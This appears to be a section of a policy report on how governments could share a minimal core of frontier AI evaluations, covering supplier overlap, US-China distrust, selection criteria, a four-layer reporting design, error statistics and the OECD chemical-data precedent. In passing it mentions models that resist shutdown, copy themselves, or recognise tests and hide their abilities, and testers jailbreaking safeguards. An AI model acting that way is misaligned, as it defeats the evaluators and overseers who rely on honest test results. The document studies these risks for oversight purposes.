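Some suppliers work for more than one government. SecureBio, for example, works for the US government and belongs to the group that won the EU's CBRN contract. The EU and the US can therefore draw on the same scarce specialists, whose experience on one project should improve their work on the next. That could make their tests more similar without any formal agreement.

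The two governments may still not be able to compare scores, because the Commission wants evaluations that only it can see and SecureBio may have to write separate questions for each client. Sharing a supplier also makes one government's tests less useful as a check on the other's. If SecureBio misjudged which step in making a pathogen is hardest, both governments could make the same mistake, and their matching results would look like confirmation.

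### China and the United States

Mutual reliance is weakest between the US and China, the two countries that build the most capable models. They have begun a dialogue on AI, but it has not yet led to a published joint evaluation. NIST lists joint tests with Britain among CAISI's publications but none with a Chinese institution. China is not a member of the Network, and an invitation is unlikely because the US aims to use the Network to "counter authoritarian influence."

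Access is also unequal. CAISSI can test most leading Chinese models without asking Beijing because they are open-weight, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with Mythos or GPT-6.2 Astra. The Shanghai laboratory has tested American models but has no known access to unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. To judge how dangerous the best American models are, Chinese officials would have to rely mostly on what American companies, CAISSI and UK AISI publish.

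The United States and China also have reasons to doubt each other's results. American officials have used CAISI's evaluations to argue that their country is ahead, and the Chinese state controls what its own institutes may say about politically sensitive risks. South Korea hopes to address this distrust by becoming a neutral evaluator, but neither government has agreed to give a third country its most capable models.

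## What could a minimal shared set of evaluations contain?

A minimal shared set could start with tests for cyber offence and for help in making biological and chemical weapons. The US, the UK, the EU, China and Japan all name these dangers, and evaluators already have at least partial tests for them. Self-replication, deception and automated AI research could be added on a trial basis, while manipulation would have to wait for better measures. Governments would only need to describe their tests in the same way and run some of the same tasks, even if they disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

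### Five criteria

A capability would belong in the shared core if it met five conditions:

- The harm crosses borders, so a test in one country is useful to others.
- Most governments already name the risk.
- A credible test exists.
- Governments can share the results without spreading dangerous knowledge.
- A result could change a decision, such as whether to warn hospitals or delay a release.

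OpenAI uses a similar filter. According to The Decoder, the company's revised Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. Governments need the extra condition about sharing because, unlike a single company, they would have to exchange results with each other.

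These criteria favour familiar dangers. A new danger usually has no test, and no government has named it yet, so it would fail two of the five criteria however serious it was. Governments would have to review the list regularly, perhaps once a year. They could also report results on a capability they were unsure about in the common format before agreeing on common tasks for it.

### Which capabilities pass?

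The table applies the criteria to the nine capabilities in the earlier coverage table. The third column shows how many of the five governments name each capability.

| Capability | Crosses borders | Governments naming it | Credible test | Shareable results | Could change a decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Include |
| Biological weapons | Yes | 5 | Yes, but slow | Scores only | Yes | Include |
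| Chemical weapons | Partly | 5 | Partly | Scores only | Yes | Include |
| Automated AI research | Yes | 3 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Trial |
| Self-replication | Yes | 3 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Trial |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | Yes | 4 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Trial |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | 4 | None public | Hardly | Yes | Wait |
| Harmful manipulation | Partly | 4 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Wait |
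| Harm from many interacting agents | Yes | 2 | Early | Yes | Unclear | Wait |

Cyber offence meets every criterion for inclusion. Several governments already publish models' scores, and officials act on them, as the NCSC did after GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy.

Biology also qualifies for the shared set, although a good uplift study takes months and governments would have to keep the questions secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that others are about to release similarly capable models with open weights. It recommends uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

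The case for including chemistry is weaker than the case for biology, because the known public-sector tests are mostly question sets and a chemical attack usually harms a smaller area than an epidemic. But instructions for a chemical weapon spread across borders as easily as those for a pathogen, and evaluators could reuse the methods and security arrangements they need for biology.

The three capabilities being trialled are precursors of loss of control. Researchers can now measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown. The Singapore Consensus treats these results as early evidence about separate skills, and calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It also lists clear red lines as something researchers still have to define. Without them, a government would not know how to respond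 if a model scored 60% on self-replication tasks.

Automated AI research has the best chance of moving up, because large American companies want governments to watch it. OpenAI has called for shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent. The US government does not yet name the risk in its main mandates for testing, but a law based on these proposals would change that.

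It is harder to decide whether a shared set should include harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote that document to meet specific regulatory obligations, which seems to be why it covers the risk again. But there is no agreed level at which manipulation becomes dangerous, and audiences differ greatly between countries, so for now governments would gain more from sharing methods for studying manipulation than from comparing scores.

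Nuclear weapons evaluations are unsuitable for a shared set for a different reason. The harm is obvious, but the test questions that matter are secret, so most governments could not write or see them. The few countries with nuclear weapons could still compare results privately.

### A design in four layers

The first layer would be a common reporting form. OpenAI's proposals and the Singapore Consensus already overlap on much of what it should contain. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluators to disclose the system they tested, the tools and software around it, how they elicited its capabilities, the resources they used and how they checked the results. The Singapore Consensus adds the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect a model's behaviour in the test to a risk in the world. If evaluators write down those assumptions, another government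 could reject their conclusion about the risk and still use their measurements.

A related form for companies, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, includes a question about whether they use risk evaluation metrics and "with what caveats". A form for government testers would need exact settings and numbers instead of descriptions of company policy.

The second layer would be a small set of public tasks that every participating institute ran. Their main use would be calibration. If two institutes got very different scores for the same model on these tasks, they would know the difference came from their set-ups or from chance, and could look for the cause.

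In the third layer, each country would keep its own secret tasks, which could draw on classified information and stay out of training data. Countries could still compare results if they used the public tasks as an anchor, as examiners do when they link two exams through a few shared questions.

A country could tell its partners how difficult its secret tasks are without showing them the tasks, by using CAISSI's capability scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose a model scores 1,200 points on the public tasks and solves 20% of the country's secret ones. Its odds of solving a secret task are one to four rather than even, so a typical secret task lies 400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 240 points above the model, at a difficulty of about 1,440. The method assumes that both sets of tasks measure the same skill, so the partners would have to check that assumption with several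 models.

Each government would still set its own thresholds, the fourth layer. CSIS argued for this in 2024, comparing shared definitions to a measuring stick on which each country picks the level of risk it will tolerate. Governments do this with cars and aircraft. Requiring a company instead to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten places would be expensive and might not make anyone safer.

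### Working through cyber offence

The design is easiest to try in cyber offence. It would start with a threat model that all participants could use, in which a criminal group with basic skills and a small budget downloads an open-weight model, gets round its safeguards, and tries to take over the network of a hospital or medium-sized company. Groups like this can often manage single steps with tools from the internet, but get stuck combining the steps. The test should therefore measure whether the model can complete a whole attack without human help.

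For the common tasks, the institutes could use one public benchmark of short exercises and one simulated network that they all install. They would test at several token budgets, since a single limit can quickly go out of date. They would also need more than the usual ten runs. With 30 runs, the chance that a model with a 10% success rate never succeeds falls from 35% to about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At UK AISI's price of roughly $85 for a long run, 30 runs would cost about $2,550.

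Each country would then add a secret network resembling the systems it worries about most. One country might imitate the old software in its hospitals, while another might imitate the systems its power companies use.

The institutes would also have to agree on security before testing started, including internet controls and live monitoring like those AISI introduced after its own incident. A country that could not meet similar conditions should use its partners' results instead of running the test. After the test, the testers would read the logs to look for cheating and faulty machines. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did.

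Suppose that country A sees the model take over the common network in 6 of 30 runs, and country B in 8 of 30. The two rates, 20% and 27%, are well within the range of chance. Together they give 14 successes in 60 runs, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 35%. On the secret networks, A sees no successes in 30 runs, while B, whose network contains older software, sees nine. The shared report could then look like this:

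| Field | Shared with the other governments | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host, how testers got round the safeguards (in general terms) | The working jailbreaks |
| Threat | Low-skilled group attacking a hospital or company | The real systems that the secret networks imitate |
| Set-up | Token budgets, number of runs, tools | None |
| Common network | 14 of 60 runs succeeded, 23% (14% to 35%) | None |
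| Secret networks | A: 0 of 30; B: 9 of 30; estimated difficulty of each | Design, weaknesses and full logs |
| Checks | Runs with cheating or broken machines | None |
| Not tested | Security staff who respond, cloud services, a human helper | None |

Countries A and B could agree on the evidence and still make opposite decisions. Country A might only watch the next version of the model, while Country B would have good reason to warn its hospitals and speed up their software updates.

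### Common tests or different ones?

Common tests make results comparable, but evaluators who use the same test also miss whatever it misses. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. Both miss it in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, but in 30% if they always fail together.

Most real cases would fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both miss the danger is

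0.09 + 0.21ρ.

The layered design would give up some of the protection of fully independent tests. If the common tasks catch half of all dangerous models, and each country's secret tasks independently catch 40% of the rest, each evaluator catches 70% overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), but both miss 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% of dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Each evaluator catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
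| Completely different tests | 70% | 9% |
| Common tasks plus secret ones | 70% | 18% |
| The same test, with the same failures | 70% | 30% |

Pooling experts could make a shared test better than either country's own. But it would have to catch 91% of dangerous models to match what two independent tests catch together if each catches 70%. Replacing national tests with a shared one would therefore probably make governments less safe, unless the national tests were very poor.

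Different tests also produce more false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so in 19% of cases when their errors are independent (1 − 0.9²), compared with 10% when they make the same errors. Common tasks would help the two governments work out whether an alarm was real.

Nobody knows the true detection rates, and two evaluators are rarely independent. They may use the same software or hire the same contractor. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could also fool both evaluators, however different their tasks were. That is another reason to vary the methods as well as the questions.

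Independent evaluators want this variety inside companies too. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. Governments could add a line for disagreements to the common form, because averaging two conflicting results would hide the conflict.

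### Who has proposed what?

Scientists from rival countries already agree on a good deal. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and CAICT. No one from CAISSI is listed. Everyone contributed in an individual capacity, so the document doesn't commit any government.

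Its most useful idea for a shared core is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. For example, Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. The contributors put some risk evaluations and carefully defined risk thresholds in this category.

Governments have made narrower proposals. AISI's October plan for common technical practices names CAISSI as a partner, but it covers how developers build and oversee models as well as testing. According to CEPA, Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has published principles and standards.

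American companies mostly want the United States to be in charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a US-led forum to set standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* sets out linked national and international standards with common measurements. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that, under the company's plan, safety institutes around the world would help set standards through the American centre. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications so that evidence from an assessment in one country can be reused in another.

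Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The leading AI companies would fund it and voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on this model. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to set up such a body themselves (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) broadly welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and the companies as another step towards self-regulation.

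An industry body could move quickly and would have access to the models. But the companies would be paying for tests of their own products. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American institute in 2023, criticized this in Tech Policy Press, writing that it "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Foreign governments would have another reason for doubt because they would have no say in the standards.

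The main Chinese proposal would put the United Nations at the centre. An expert group of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, published it in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The report notes that only a few countries take part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models, and it proposes shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, early warnings across borders, and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. AI Safety in China noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the plan had more support from experts than from political leaders.

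These proposals disagree more about who should be in charge than about what to test. A US-led body would have the best access to models but would probably exclude China. A UN body could include everyone, but governments would hardly trust it with secret questions about weapons. The layered design avoids part of this problem, because any country could use the form and the public tasks without joining anything, and would share secret results only with partners it trusted.

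Even rival countries might share their most serious findings. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing a warning with China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such a dialogue could also cover test results that cross an agreed threshold.

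### The OECD's system for chemical safety data

Governments already accept each other's tests of chemicals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept its data when they assess a chemical's safety.

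National inspectors check the laboratories, and every ten years a team from other countries checks the inspectors. Companies can report a country that rejects a valid study. Seven countries outside the OECD have also joined: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The members also agreed on a minimum set of data that governments should receive before a new chemical goes on sale, which is close to a shared core of evaluations.

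A country has to accept the data but can reach its own conclusion, so it can ban a chemical that its neighbour allows. Governments in the layered design would likewise set their own thresholds.

The system saves a lot of money because chemical tests are expensive. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* puts the cost of testing one new pesticide ingredient at about €21.5 million. It estimates that without the system, countries would reject 30% of each other's data on industrial chemicals and 35% on new pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), and companies would have to repeat the tests. The yearly savings are about €318 million and the costs are €8.4 million. The net figure of more than €309 million comes from the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019). This estimate is rough because it relies on surveys and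 a comparison with a hypothetical world without the system. It also leaves out the income companies would lose if repeated tests delayed their products.

Unlike a chemical, an AI system can change after it is tested. Its developer can update the model the next week, and a user can give it better tools or more computing power. A model can also train on the test or detect that it is being tested.

Running an AI test can be cheap, but building one takes scarce experts, as Zero Energy showed. At least in cyber offence, governments would therefore save more by sharing tasks and software than by accepting each other's scores. Accepting a partner's results would save much more in biology, where laboratory studies are slow and expensive.

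The OECD's members built trust gradually, starting in 1971 with a few dangerous substances, such as mercury, and adopting the binding decision ten years later. AI evaluators have no binding agreement, no inspectors and far less settled methods. The closest proposal for inspecting them is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), under which a US federal body would accredit private testers and assign them to companies. Internationally, Microsoft wants governments to recognise each other's assessments where their requirements and methods are equivalent. Most tests would not meet that condition today, so governments would first have to make their methods more alike.

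### Objections to a shared core

Secrecy is the most immediate problem. Publishing a test can show an attacker what to look for or a developer what to hide. Taylor replies that cryptography settled this question long ago, because the algorithms that protect American government systems are public and experts trust them because anyone can examine them. That argument works reasonably well for testing methods and many cyber tasks, but not for biology. With a cipher, only the key has to stay secret, while a good question about growing a pathogen may itself contain the dangerous information.

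Publishing even a score without further detail could do harm. If governments announced that a certain open-weight model was the first to give real help with a weapon, they would be telling criminals which model to download. Governments might have to tell each other, the developer and the companies that sell synthetic DNA some time before they told the public.

Developers would also train their models on any public task, deliberately or not. Secret tasks of equal difficulty would help to expose this, since a model that did much better on the public ones would be suspect. CAISI found a similar gap between its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the developer's. The Singapore Consensus suggests going further with "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the exact test. That would need secure infrastructure that evaluators mostly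 don't have yet.

Critics could also say that it is too early to standardise anything. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and warn that new safety practices often conflict with established risk management. Tests become outdated quickly, and the OECD acknowledges that reaching consensus may become slower as chemical safety gets more complex and more parties join. These are good reasons not to fix a list of tasks in a treaty, but weaker reasons not to agree on a common form, which would stay useful when the tasks changed. The institutes could give every public task an expiry date and replace it early once the best models solved nearly all of it.

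Access is a bigger obstacle than sovereignty. No government would have to give up its own tests, secrets or thresholds, but a common form is of little use to a country that cannot get the model. The institutes could therefore begin with open-weight models, which concern every country because a release in one reaches all the others.

The shared core could easily become the most that any institute tests. Ministers might cut the budget for everything outside it, and companies might argue that a model which passed the common tasks needed no more testing. The "not tested" line in the form would show such gaps, but institutes would still need money to fill them. Governments could limit the size of the core, for example to a fixed share of each institute's staff time, so that the rest remained free for local and experimental work. The danger would be greatest for the smallest institutes, and a team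 of six should probably run the common tasks only on models that matter in its own country.

The last objection is that a core set of evaluations covering only weapons and hacking leaves out harms that people already suffer. The Singapore Consensus cites estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in the past year that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes. It regards the science of preventing such abuse as comparatively mature and says the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. By that account, child safety is in some ways readier for a shared standard than biology.

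This objection is partly right. The harm crosses borders, and countries could share safeguard tests, filters for training data and detection tools. But because direct tests could create illegal material, child safety needs its own shared programme with different methods and experts. Discrimination is less suited to common tasks because its legal definition and the ways it shows up in language vary by country. Governments could still report their discrimination results in the same format.
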